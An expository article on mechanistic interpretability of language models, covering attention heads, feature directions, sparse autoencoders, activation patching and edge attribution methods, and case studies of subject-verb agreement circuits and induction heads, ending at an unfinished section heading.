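# Attention heads and feature directions in language models: what has been mapped and how fragile the mappings are

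## Attention heads, feature directions and how a role is assigned to them

A language model takes text and computes a score for every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are networks built as a stack of similar layers. Training sets the millions or billions of numbers inside them, and nobody decides what a given number is for. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to establish which parts of a trained network produce which behavior.

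Attention heads and directions are two kinds of component that recur in this work. An attention head is a unit that copies information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. A direction is a fixed vector in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Researchers treat how far an activation extends along that vector as a measure of some property, such as whether the text is French. The value of claims about what a head or direction does depends on how researchers reached them, and the field's record is mixed. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 29-author review, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) regret that researchers have so often treated hypotheses about components as conclusions.

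### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments) and turns each into a vector, its embedding. Every layer then has two blocks. The attention block holds several heads working side by side, and only there does information pass between positions. The MLP block (for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. Both blocks add their output to a running vector at each position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their analysis on this addition. At the end of the network, the stream at a given position is simply

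x_final = embedding + Σ (outputs of all heads) + Σ (outputs of all MLP blocks).

The final matrix, the unembedding, converts x_final into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Apart from a rescaling step called layer normalization, that conversion is linear, so a logit splits into separate contributions from each head and each MLP block. Claims about a head's role rely heavily on this decomposition.

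A head itself performs two operations. Consider the opening "The keys on the cabinet", which Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, use as a test of grammatical agreement. The next word should be "are", and the evidence for that sits three words before the end. The query-key operation settles where the head takes information from. It multiplies the residual vector at the current position by a query matrix W_Q and the vector at each available position by a key matrix W_K, and the dot products of the results are raw scores. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

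A = softmax(xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x).

If the score at "cabinet" is 3 for "keys" and 0 for the other four words, softmax gives "keys" a weight of 0.83 and each of the others about 0.04. The output-value operation then settles what the head copies. A value matrix W_V extracts something from the vector at each position j, the weights mix the extracts, and an output matrix W_O writes the mixture into the stream at position i:

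h(x)_i = Σ_j A_ij W_O W_V x_j.

The formula for A does not include the matrices W_V and W_O, so a head could put nearly all its weight on "keys" and copy the fact that the word is plural, or that it is a noun, or nothing useful. Elhage and colleagues worked all this out on toy models with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, and they conceded that they had had far less success with MLP blocks.

### Directions and where they come from

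An attention head copies a vector, and calling that vector "plural" requires a way to read a property from it. Suppose the residual stream had only two dimensions, and activations at the subject averaged (1, 2) over a set of singular sentences and (4, 6) over plural ones. The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is d = (0.6, 0.8). We project a new activation onto d by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The activation (5, 4) projects to 5 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 6.2, and (3, 1) projects to 2.6. The plural mean projects to 7.2 and the singular mean to 2.2, so (5, 4) lies towards the plural end and (3, 1) towards the singular. We can also use d to intervene on an activation. Subtracting 2.6 × d from (3, 1) gives (1.44, −1.08), which has zero projection on d and the same component perpendicular to d as before.

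Researchers can get a direction from labelled data by taking a difference of means or by training a probe, which is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. If the probe is linear, its weights are a direction. Both methods require someone to have thought of the property beforehand and labelled examples of it. A probe also detects only correlation. Sharkey and colleagues point out that it can succeed on activations that play no part in producing the model's output.

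Neurons provide directions without requiring any labels. A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden layer in an MLP block, so in two dimensions the neurons would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and projecting onto one means reading off a coordinate. The MLP block applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, which gives some reason to expect these axes to be meaningful. This reason doesn't apply to the residual stream, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behavior.

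Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A proposed explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. For example, a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can hold five features if their directions are spaced 72 degrees apart. A feature present with strength 1 then registers as 0.31 along each of the two neighboring directions and −0.81 along the other two. If features rarely occur together, a threshold slightly above 0.31 filters out this interference.

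In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, and they overlapped. Superposition can therefore happen, at least in toy models, but whether it explains the mixed neurons of real language models is still disputed.

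If the hypothesis is right, the neuron is the wrong unit, and one should look for a longer list of directions of which only a few are active at any moment. That is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. For an activation x, the version that Bricken and colleagues used computes

f = ReLU(W_e (x − b_d) + b_e) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d,

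where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the directions, the entries of f say how much of each is present, and b_d and b_e are constant offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimize, on average over a large number of activations,

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a constant λ times the sum of the entries of f, and it drives most of those entries to zero. Bricken and colleagues took 8 billion activations from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on them. They studied one dictionary, with 4,096 directions, in detail.

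People or other language models name the directions after training. The loss doesn't measure meaning or what the rest of the network does with x, so a low loss is no evidence that a direction has a role. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested how well different kinds of direction pick out a variable that a model uses in a task, such as the carried digit in an addition. SAE features did no better than plain neurons, and a method trained with supervision on the variable did better than both. Dictionaries also vary with the data and random seed used to train them.

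### Tests of a role

The easiest test is inspection. For a head, researchers plot the attention weights over some sentences; for a neuron or direction, they collect the passages on which it is most active and look for what those passages have in common. Both methods are useful for generating hypotheses but poor at confirming them. An attention pattern shows the query-key half of a head but not what the head copies. Top-activating passages can be misleading too. Sharkey and colleagues recount a 2021 experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues on BERT, an early Google language model, in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the passages came from. Readers can find a plausible theme even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

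Direct logit attribution relies on the residual stream being a sum. Multiplying a single head's output by the unembedding gives that head's direct contribution to, for example, the logit difference between "are" and "is". The calculation omits indirect effects, so a head that passes on the information that the subject is plural to a later head, which then raises the logit for "are", may score close to zero even though the answer depends on it.

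Detecting indirect effects requires intervening in the computation. Ablation removes a component's contribution, either by setting it to zero or by replacing it with its average over many texts, and measures how the model's output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, mildly prefer the average, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network. Neither method shows exactly what information the component carried. If the model stops producing "are", the component may have carried the number of the subject, or only the information that the text is English. Ablation can also understate a component's importance. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, completes sentences that end just before a name. In a typical one, Mary and John go to a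 store, John gives something to someone, and the model correctly supplies "Mary". When one of the heads that supply the name is ablated, a backup head partly compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which such backups made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

Activation patching helps narrow down an activation's role by replacing it with one from a different run of the same model. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, describes the method with two prompts and three passes. The model first processes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the experimenter saves its activations. It then processes "The Colosseum is in", for which the normal answer is "Rome". In the third pass, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the experimenter overwrites the activation at one layer and position with the saved one. If the output shifts towards "Paris", that activation carried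 information that distinguishes the two prompts.

Everything the prompts have in common stays constant, so the method isolates the effect of what differs between them, but it cannot detect components that make the answer a city, whichever city it is. If the experimenter had used an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt as the source, the patch would have traced the language of the text instead of the landmark.

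The direction of patching also affects which components an experiment finds. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish denoising from noising. Denoising puts an activation from the clean prompt into the run on the altered prompt to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behavior. Noising does the reverse to test whether the activation is necessary. Suppose a component C works only if A and B both give it the right input. Restoring either one alone has no effect, so an experimenter who only denoises, one component at a time, will miss both. If C needs just one of the two, as with backup heads, corrupting either one alone does no harm, so an experimenter who only noises will miss both.

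### Scoring every connection, and checking the result

Single components seldom produce a behavior alone, so researchers look for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that together account for it. A connection, or edge, runs from any component to any later one that takes in its output, and there are many: Hanna and colleagues count 32,491 in GPT-2 small. Patching each in turn takes a separate pass through the model every time. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects together from two forward passes and one backward pass, the computation that yields slopes (gradients). For an edge from component u to component v, the estimated change in the loss is

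(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ ∇_v L,

where z_u is the output of u on the clean prompt, z′_u its output on the altered one, and ∇_v L the slope of the loss with respect to the input of v. The loss here is the task score with its sign reversed, for instance minus the logit difference.

A slope at one point can mislead. Let the loss be −min(a, 1), and let the activation a be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the altered one. Patching raises the loss from −1 to 0, a change of 1. At a = 3, however, the curve is flat, so EAP multiplies −3 by 0 and reports no effect. Hanna and colleagues' remedy, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the slope over m points on the straight line between the two embedded prompts:

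(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ (1/m) Σ_k ∇_v L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)), for k = 1 to m,

with z and z′ now standing for the embedded prompts. With m = 5, the number they chose, and assuming that a moves in step with the prompt, the example gives 0.6. More points bring it closer to 1. The method still needs an altered prompt that lines up with the clean one, a requirement that *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes for the whole family, and free-running text rarely offers such pairs.

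High scores on individual edges do not guarantee that the edges work as a set. The usual check is faithfulness, the share of the full model's behavior that remains when only the circuit is left to respond to the input. One runs the model with every edge outside the circuit ablated or patched, and computes

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is now the task score, usually the logit difference, for the circuit C, the full model M and the model with everything ablated, ∅. If the three scores are 2.9, 3.5 and −0.5, faithfulness is 3.4 / 4.0 = 0.85, which happens to be the level Hanna and colleagues aimed for with 1 to 2 percent of the edges. On subject-verb agreement, EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, and EAP-IG did much better. On the Mary and John sentences both stalled around 0.6, where exact patching passed 0.8. Across the tasks and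 models of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues found EAP-IG the best method on average. Exact patching did not always win, perhaps because its cost limited them to fewer examples, perhaps because it too scores edges one at a time.

The formula is ambiguous because "ablated" can mean several things. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had measured faithfulness in the same way. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole components and reported 87 percent for their circuit. When Miller and colleagues instead ablated edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100 percent. They concluded that the ablation partly defines the task. For example, setting activations to zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so the circuit has to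 supply it, whereas replacing activations with their average over similar sentences preserves that information.

### Three changes that put a mapping to the test

Strictly speaking, a role assigned by these means applies only to one set of prompts, one trained model and one method of analysis. The easiest way to test whether it holds more widely is to change the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda state that patching supports no claim about behavior outside the prompts it used, and many studies generate all their prompts from a few templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for names or nouns. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) took circuits that EAP had found in GPT-2 on one template for the Mary and John task and scored them on others. A circuit found on sentences with two people had a faithfulness of 0.07 on its own template and −0.62 on sentences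 with three people. Because the circuit scored poorly even on its own template, the drop is not clear evidence of a failure to generalize.

A new training run also makes it hard to decide what counts as the same component. Training starts from random numbers, so the same recipe with a different seed produces a different model. The outputs of the heads in a layer are added together, so their order is arbitrary, and L13H7 (head 7 in layer 13) in one model has no particular relation to L13H7 in another. The coordinates of a direction in the residual stream can't be compared between models either, because the whole space can be rotated without changing the model's output. A role can still recur, in that the new model may have a head that does the same job or a direction that responds to the same texts.

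The third change is to the method, while the model and the prompts stay the same. A common way to compare circuits is the Jaccard overlap, the number of items two sets share divided by the number in either. Two circuits of ten heads with five in common score 5/15, or 0.33. Measuring overlap does not replace testing faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming the country of a capital with one for naming the category of a thing (diamonds are gems). The two overlapped by 0.58 in their components, yet the category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals and the capital circuit only 0.2 on categories. Still, a low overlap between two analyses of the same behavior needs explaining. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared EAP-IG with a second attribution method, relevance patching, on six tasks in five models. For the same task, the two methods'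 circuits of heads and MLP blocks overlapped by 0.23 on average. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, so in this comparison the choice of method affected the list of components more than the choice of task did.

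## A head that carries the number of the subject

Subject-verb agreement is convenient to trace because English has pairs of sentences that differ in one word, the model has only two verb forms to choose between, and the noun that determines the verb form can come well before the verb. Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024), in *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, traced agreement in Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google. They found an attention head, L13H7, that writes the subject's number into the residual stream as a direction.

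### From the noun to the verb in Gemma 2B

Ferrando and Costa-jussà's English sentences all follow one pattern. "The executive that embarrassed the manager" takes "has", and "The executives that embarrassed the manager" takes "have". The noun nearest the verb is "manager", so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would get the plural sentence wrong. They patched activations from one sentence of each pair into the other and tracked the logit difference between the two verbs.

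They first patched whole residual vectors. In the early layers, replacing the vector at the subject noun flipped the prediction. In later layers, the effect appeared at the last position, where the model predicts the verb. One or more attention heads had to be moving the subject's number from the noun to that position, and the attention block of layer 13 stood out. When they patched each head separately at the last position, L13H7 had the largest effect in the model and L17H4 the second largest.

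Most of the direct push on the verb comes later. Direct logit attribution credits the larger part of the logit difference to the MLP blocks of layers 13 to 16, above all the one in layer 13, where a single neuron, number 2069, leads the contribution. Gemma's MLP blocks are gated, which means that a neuron's value is a product:

neuron = g(x · w_gate) × (x · w_in).

The function g maps most of its negative inputs to near zero and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron's activation can too. When the activation of neuron 2069 is positive, it raises the logits of "are" and "were", and when it is negative, it raises those of "is", "has" and "was".

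In each layer of Gemma, the attention block runs before the MLP block, so L13H7's output can reach the neurons of layer 13. To connect the head to the neuron, Ferrando and Costa-jussà took the dot product of the head's output with the neuron's w_in. It was negative for singular subjects and positive for plural ones, which matches the verbs that the neuron promotes. They also used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the head's outputs vary most. This direction, the first component, cleanly separated singular from plural. The design somewhat favors this result because number is the one thing that differs within every pair, but the nouns and verbs also vary from pair to pair, and that variation could have dominated the first component.

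L13H7 spreads its attention broadly over the sentence, whereas L17H4, which has a smaller effect, attends to the subject noun. Anyone who had judged the heads by their attention patterns would probably have picked L17H4 as the agreement head. L13H7 may be able to collect the subject's number from several positions, because the patching results show that "that" and "embarrassed" also receive information from the subject in the middle layers. Another head, L17H7, lowers the logit of the correct verb relative to the incorrect one, which Ferrando and Costa-jussà report without explaining. They did not compute the faithfulness of L13H7 and its neurons as a set, so it is unknown how much of the model's agreement these components account for.

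### An English direction in Spanish sentences

The same paper includes a Spanish set built on the same pattern, using nouns and verbs that GPT-4 supplied and keeping only words that Gemma treats as single tokens. The correct next verb is "era" after "El ingeniero que ayudó al cantante" and "eran" after "Los ingenieros que ayudaron al cantante". Patching again showed a positive effect for L13H7 and L17H4 and a negative one for L17H7. The Spanish pairs are less controlled than the English ones because the article and the first verb change along with the noun, so any of the three words could supply the number.

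The MLP blocks differed more. The one in layer 17 contributed much more in Spanish than in English. After a singular subject, L13H7's output pushes the gate of neuron 1138 in this block towards zero, so the neuron stays inactive. After a plural subject, the gate opens and the neuron promotes plural verb forms from several languages other than English, such as Italian "abbiano" and French "ont".

For the steering test, Ferrando and Costa-jussà computed the first principal component from 50 English examples and scaled it to the length of the head's output. Adding it to that output in Spanish sentences with a singular subject flipped the model's average preference to the plural verb, and subtracting it in sentences with a plural subject flipped the preference to the singular. Other predictions hardly changed. In the example they print, "de", "se" and "en" remained the three most likely next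 tokens, while the singular forms "era", "es" and "fue" dropped out of the top ten and the plurals "son" and "eran" entered it.

The steering result is better evidence than the clean separation, which is only a correlation. It also makes it unlikely that the direction is just a trace of English word forms. But the added vector is as long as the head's entire normal output, so the test shows that later layers respond to the direction but is a poor guide to how much ordinary agreement depends on it. Ferrando and Costa-jussà caution that they studied one model and two languages.

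### Subjects next to the verb and subjects further away

In all these sentences, other words separate the subject from the verb. Work on earlier models gives some reason to doubt that the result carries over to "The executive has", where nothing separates them. In *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021), Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues tested Transformer-XL, XLNet and five sizes of GPT-2 on six constructions, with 300 prompts each. They swapped the number of the subject and measured the relative change in the ratio between the probabilities of the singular and plural verb forms. A model that favors the right form 40 to 1, whether the subject is singular or plural, scores 40 × 40 − 1 = 1,599. GPT-2 scored between 1,000 and 5,000 when the subject came right before the verb.

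They then replaced one neuron's activation at a time with the value it takes when the subject has the other number. Averaged over the most influential 5 percent of neurons in each layer, the effects followed two patterns. When the subject was next to the verb, the effect kept rising towards the top layers. When anything separated them, even a single adverb ("The kids gently admire"), the effect peaked in the lowest layer and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero at the top. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 and Transformer-XL have two distinct agreement mechanisms. XLNet showed only the second pattern, perhaps because its training presents the words of a text in many different orders. The evidence is indirect because the patterns show where the influential neurons are, but not what they compute.

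Finlayson and colleagues found no consistent effect from attention heads. When they swapped the subject's number in GPT-2 small, the effects were split between positive and negative and nearly canceled out, and they suspected these were noise. But Hanna's *Learning to Agree*, a poster on work in progress, reports a head like L13H7 in another small model, Pythia-160m, one of a family of open models built for research on training. That head, L6H4, passes the subject's number to the MLP blocks of layers 8 to 10, and its output raises the model's scores for "are" and "were", along with French "sont" and Dutch "hebben".

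The head that does most to carry number can also change during training. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) follows agreement through the training of Pythia models across seeds, and finds that a different head becomes dominant and the neurons that control agreement come to rely on it. The claim that L13H7 carries number therefore applies to the finished Gemma 2B, though more than one model supports the general claim that some head carries number to the verb.

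### Agreement under new data and new wording

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, examined how much an agreement circuit changes with the sentences used to find it. They studied GPT-2 and Pythia models, not Gemma 2B, so their results apply to L13H7 only by analogy. They distinguish three problems with circuits found by EAP-IG. Resampling variance is how much a circuit changes when new sentences are drawn from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is how much it changes when the same task is worded differently. Sample-wise variance is how much a circuit's faithfulness score varies between sentences, since a circuit that is faithful on average can appear extremely unfaithful on particular ones.

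Their remedy for resampling variance is a new way to score edges, conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP). Like EAP-IG, it uses slopes at K steps between the altered prompt and the clean one. Let a_k be an activation at step k and s_k the slope of the task score with respect to that activation. The two methods then compute

EAP-IG: (a_K − a_0) × (1/K) Σ_k s_k

CEAP: Σ_k (a_{k+1} − a_k) × s_k, both for k = 0 to K − 1.

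EAP-IG gives every slope the same weight, as if the activation moved evenly along the path. CEAP weights each slope by how far the activation moves at that step. Suppose the task score is min(a, 1), and a rises from 0 to 1 over the first two-thirds of the path and from 1 to 3 over the last third. The true change in the score is 1. The slope is 1 for the first two-thirds of the path and 0 afterwards, so EAP-IG multiplies the total change in a by the average slope and gets 3 × 2/3 = 2. Using more steps does not correct this. CEAP multiplies each change in a by the slope over that stretch and gets 1 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 1.

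Wu and colleagues prove a general version of this. When an output is a sum of separate branches, as the residual stream is, CEAP ranks the branches by how much patching each would change the output, while EAP-IG can rank them wrongly. To measure stability, they took about 10,000 sentences per task, drew four sets of 1,000, found a circuit on each set and computed the Jaccard overlap between every pair of circuits. Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but they were not consistently more faithful. The theorem concerns ranking, not variation between samples. Wu and colleagues interpret the overlap measurements as a sign that EAP-IG is a noisy version of CEAP and therefore less stable.

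A better score cannot remove the variance from rephrasing if the model processes different wordings through different components. To find out whether it does, they found a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 agreement sentences from 15 pairs of templates. One of the templates, "The [noun] that [verb] the [noun]", has the same construction as the English sentences used on Gemma; others include "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] said the [noun]". The templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. The overlap within groups rules out the explanation that circuits for single sentences are too noisy to match.

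They also tried one sentence's circuit on another. The circuit for "The senators like to watch television shows and" had 712 edges and the one for "The teachers the parent" had 754. The two circuits shared 164 edges, a Jaccard overlap of 0.13. On the teachers sentence, the full model favored the right verb form by 0.12 in probability, but the senators circuit favored the wrong form by 0.22. The teachers circuit worked much better on the senators sentence, where the preference for the right form fell only from 0.35 to 0.26. The subject is next to the missing verb in the teachers sentence and six words away from it in the senators sentence. The same contrast separated Finlayson and colleagues' two profiles, but one pair of sentences cannot show that distance is the cause.

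Averaging over templates, the usual practice, does not solve the problem. An edge that matters for half of the sentences gets about half its score, and the resulting circuit is a blend that depends on how many sentences of each type the dataset contains. Wu and colleagues also tested models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, hoping this would merge the circuits. On a task of closing quotation marks in computer code, the mean overlap across templates rose from 0.31 to 0.34 as the number of nonzero weights fell from 14.8 million to 0.9 million. But the overlap between different tasks rose by a comparable amount, and an ordinary dense model reached 0.37.

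They argue from these results that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in unlimited ways. That is a stronger conclusion than the agreement data support. In GPT-2 small, 15 pairs of templates produced two groups, so not every new template brought a new circuit. Different edges can also, in principle, carry out the same mechanism. And edge overlap is a stricter standard than head overlap, because two circuits can use the same head with different inputs and outputs. The results are therefore a reason to test L13H7 in Gemma 2B on other constructions, but they don't show that it would fail.

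Wu and colleagues consider sample-wise variance largely benign. Faithfulness is a ratio with an ideal value of 1, and they measure unfaithfulness as its distance from 1. Suppose swapping the subject's number changes the full model's score by 0.5 on one sentence and by 0.001 on another, and a circuit falls short by 0.02 on both. Its unfaithfulness is 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04 on the first and 0.02 / 0.001 = 20 on the second. Wu and colleagues found values this extreme for a sentence whose template otherwise gave low ones. The full model tended to react weakly to sentences with very high unfaithfulness, and the absolute gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller on them. They therefore prefer to add up the effects over all sentences before dividing, which gives an unfaithfulness of 0.04 / 0.501 = 0.08 in the example, while averaging the two ratios gives about 10.

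The division explains only part of the variation. When the model reacts more strongly to a sentence, the most important edges contribute more while the minor edges contribute about the same, a pattern that Wu and colleagues call selective contribution scaling. When the reaction is weak, edges outside the circuit therefore make up a larger share of the total, and the circuit explains a smaller share of the model's behavior, even if the unexplained amount is small in absolute terms.

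### A circuit that grows and units that overlap

In *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2*, Africa (2025) tested a circuit in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, by starting with the simplest sentences and adding complications. The base case is a singular name such as "Alice", after which "walks" should score higher than "walk". Africa ranked the heads by patching, added those that improved accuracy, and replaced the outputs of all other heads with activations from randomly chosen prompts. Africa then added heads to the base circuit for each complication.

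| Setting | Heads in the circuit | Circuit accuracy | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base ("Alice") | 12 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Plural ("Alice and Bob") | 23 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Pronoun ("She") | 22 | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Negation ("Alice does not") | 29 | 0.53 | 0.91 |
| Past tense | 55 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Opening adverb ("Surprisingly, Alice") | 82 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Irregular verb | 97 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| All combined | 125 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

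Guessing between two forms gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the circuit for plurals barely works. The 12-head base circuit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the base case contains only singular subjects, and a circuit that preferred "walks" after any name would pass without representing number. The 125-head circuit includes 87 percent of all the heads, so it explains little. Africa warns that adding heads one at a time can miss combinations that work only together, and that some of the chosen heads may simply attend to the first word. The search also left out the MLP blocks, which in Gemma 2B contribute most of the direct effect on the verb.

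L6H0, a head in the base circuit, shows how unreliable a label based on attention can be. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) lists it among four heads of GPT-2 small that Ryu and Lewis classified in 2021 as subject-verb heads. They used this label if a head's strongest attention from a verb went to the subject at least 10 percent more often than expected from the subject's usual position. On short sentences such as "Alice walks", Africa put L6H0 among the heads whose attention stays mostly on the current word or spreads evenly, whether or not the subject and verb agree.

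The most favorable evidence for a common basis of agreement comes from *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2026), which examines individual coordinates of the residual stream in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. The study used 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, each pair with one grammatical and one ungrammatical version. For each set, the researchers selected the 1 percent of coordinates, which they call units, whose activation differed most between the two versions. The units selected from two halves of the same set overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, against 1 percent by chance. Setting the selected units to zero lowered accuracy on new pairs by 7.6 points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect varied widely between models, with a drop of 20.9 points in Gemma-3-4B, a later relative of Gemma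 2B, and 0.8 in a DeepSeek model.

Test sets for subject-verb agreement shared 40 percent of their units with one another, 23 percent with sets for other kinds of agreement, such as "these books" or "the girl saw herself", and 7 percent with sets for the rest of grammar. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models, and they found a partly similar pattern in Russian and Chinese. One of their controls weakens the contrast, because the agreement units also overlapped by 13 percent with the units that responded when they swapped nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning but keep it grammatical. They also describe the evidence for sharing as mainly correlational, because they did not test whether the shared units in particular support several kinds of agreement.

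These findings conflict less than they seem to with the separate circuits in GPT-2 small, partly because the studies describe similar overlaps differently. Two sets of equal size that share 23 percent of their members have a Jaccard overlap of 0.23 / 1.77, or 0.13. That is about the same as the overlap between the senators and teachers circuits, which Wu and colleagues call small. Both overlaps are far above chance but far from complete. The two studies also test for different things. A unit that reacts to an ungrammatical sentence registers that subject and verb don't match, but it need not carry the subject's number to the verb, which is the role that Ferrando and Costa-jussà assigned to L13H7.

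## Previous-token and induction heads, and whether they return when a model is retrained

Induction heads copy text that has occurred before, a simpler job than tracking subject-verb agreement, which linguists described long before anyone looked for it in a network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, considers induction heads good candidates for components that recur across models. Their job concerns sequences of tokens, the material a language model works with, and directly helps predict the next token.

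### Copying with two heads

Suppose a text contains the tokens Q F T B Q. If the pattern repeats, the next token will be F. To predict F, a head at the second Q has to attend to the earlier F, but that token's embedding contains no information about the preceding Q. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer models solve this problem with one head in each layer.

The one in the earlier layer is a previous-token head. At every position it attends to the position just before and writes the identity of that token into the residual stream, so each token then carries a mark of its predecessor:

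| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Q | F | T | B | Q |
| Mark | none | after Q | after F | after T | after B |

The induction head is the one in the later layer. Its query at position 5 encodes the current token, Q, and its keys encode the marks. The query matches the key at position 2, so the head puts most of its attention on F. Its output-value matrices then copy F, which raises the logit of F as the next token. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training.

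GPT-2 seems to reach the same result through a different mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that an earlier head attends from the second Q to the first and copies the first Q's position, which is 1. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one, so the head attends to position 2.

Olsson and colleagues could not read such mechanisms off the weights of large models, so they defined induction heads by behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, write the usual score for prefix matching as

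PM(h) = (1/(s − 1)) Σ_i A_{s+i, i+1}, for i = 1 to s − 1,

where s random tokens appear twice in a row and A_{s+i, i+1} is the attention from the second copy of token i to the token after its first copy. A perfect head scores 1. With s = 50, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores less than 0.02.

### The claim about learning from the prompt

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most of it, even in large models. They mainly measured how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, rather than its success on tasks. Later work calls this difference in loss the token-loss difference. The loss at a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token,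 measured in nats.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference in loss between early and late tokens in a text rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. At 0.4 nats, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, which cannot chain two heads, developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

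Timing alone leaves room for a common cause. Models might learn at that point to chain heads across layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible too. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture so that one head could do the work of two. Each key became a mixture of the key at its own position and the one before:

k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

where α is a number that training sets for each head and σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1. One-layer models now showed the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is sufficient for the jump. It does not exclude other contributions in large models.

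The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLP blocks, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

| Induction heads account for | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
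| some in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| most in-context learning | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also gives examples from large models of induction heads that do more than copy. In a model with 13 billion parameters, one head that passed the random-token test also handled lines such as "July bird: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a color and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the correct category. Another head attended to the matching words of a sentence in a different language. The paper suggests that such heads match on meaning instead of exact tokens, but a few examples cannot show how much of in-context learning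 works this way.

### Heads that copy a token and heads that carry a task

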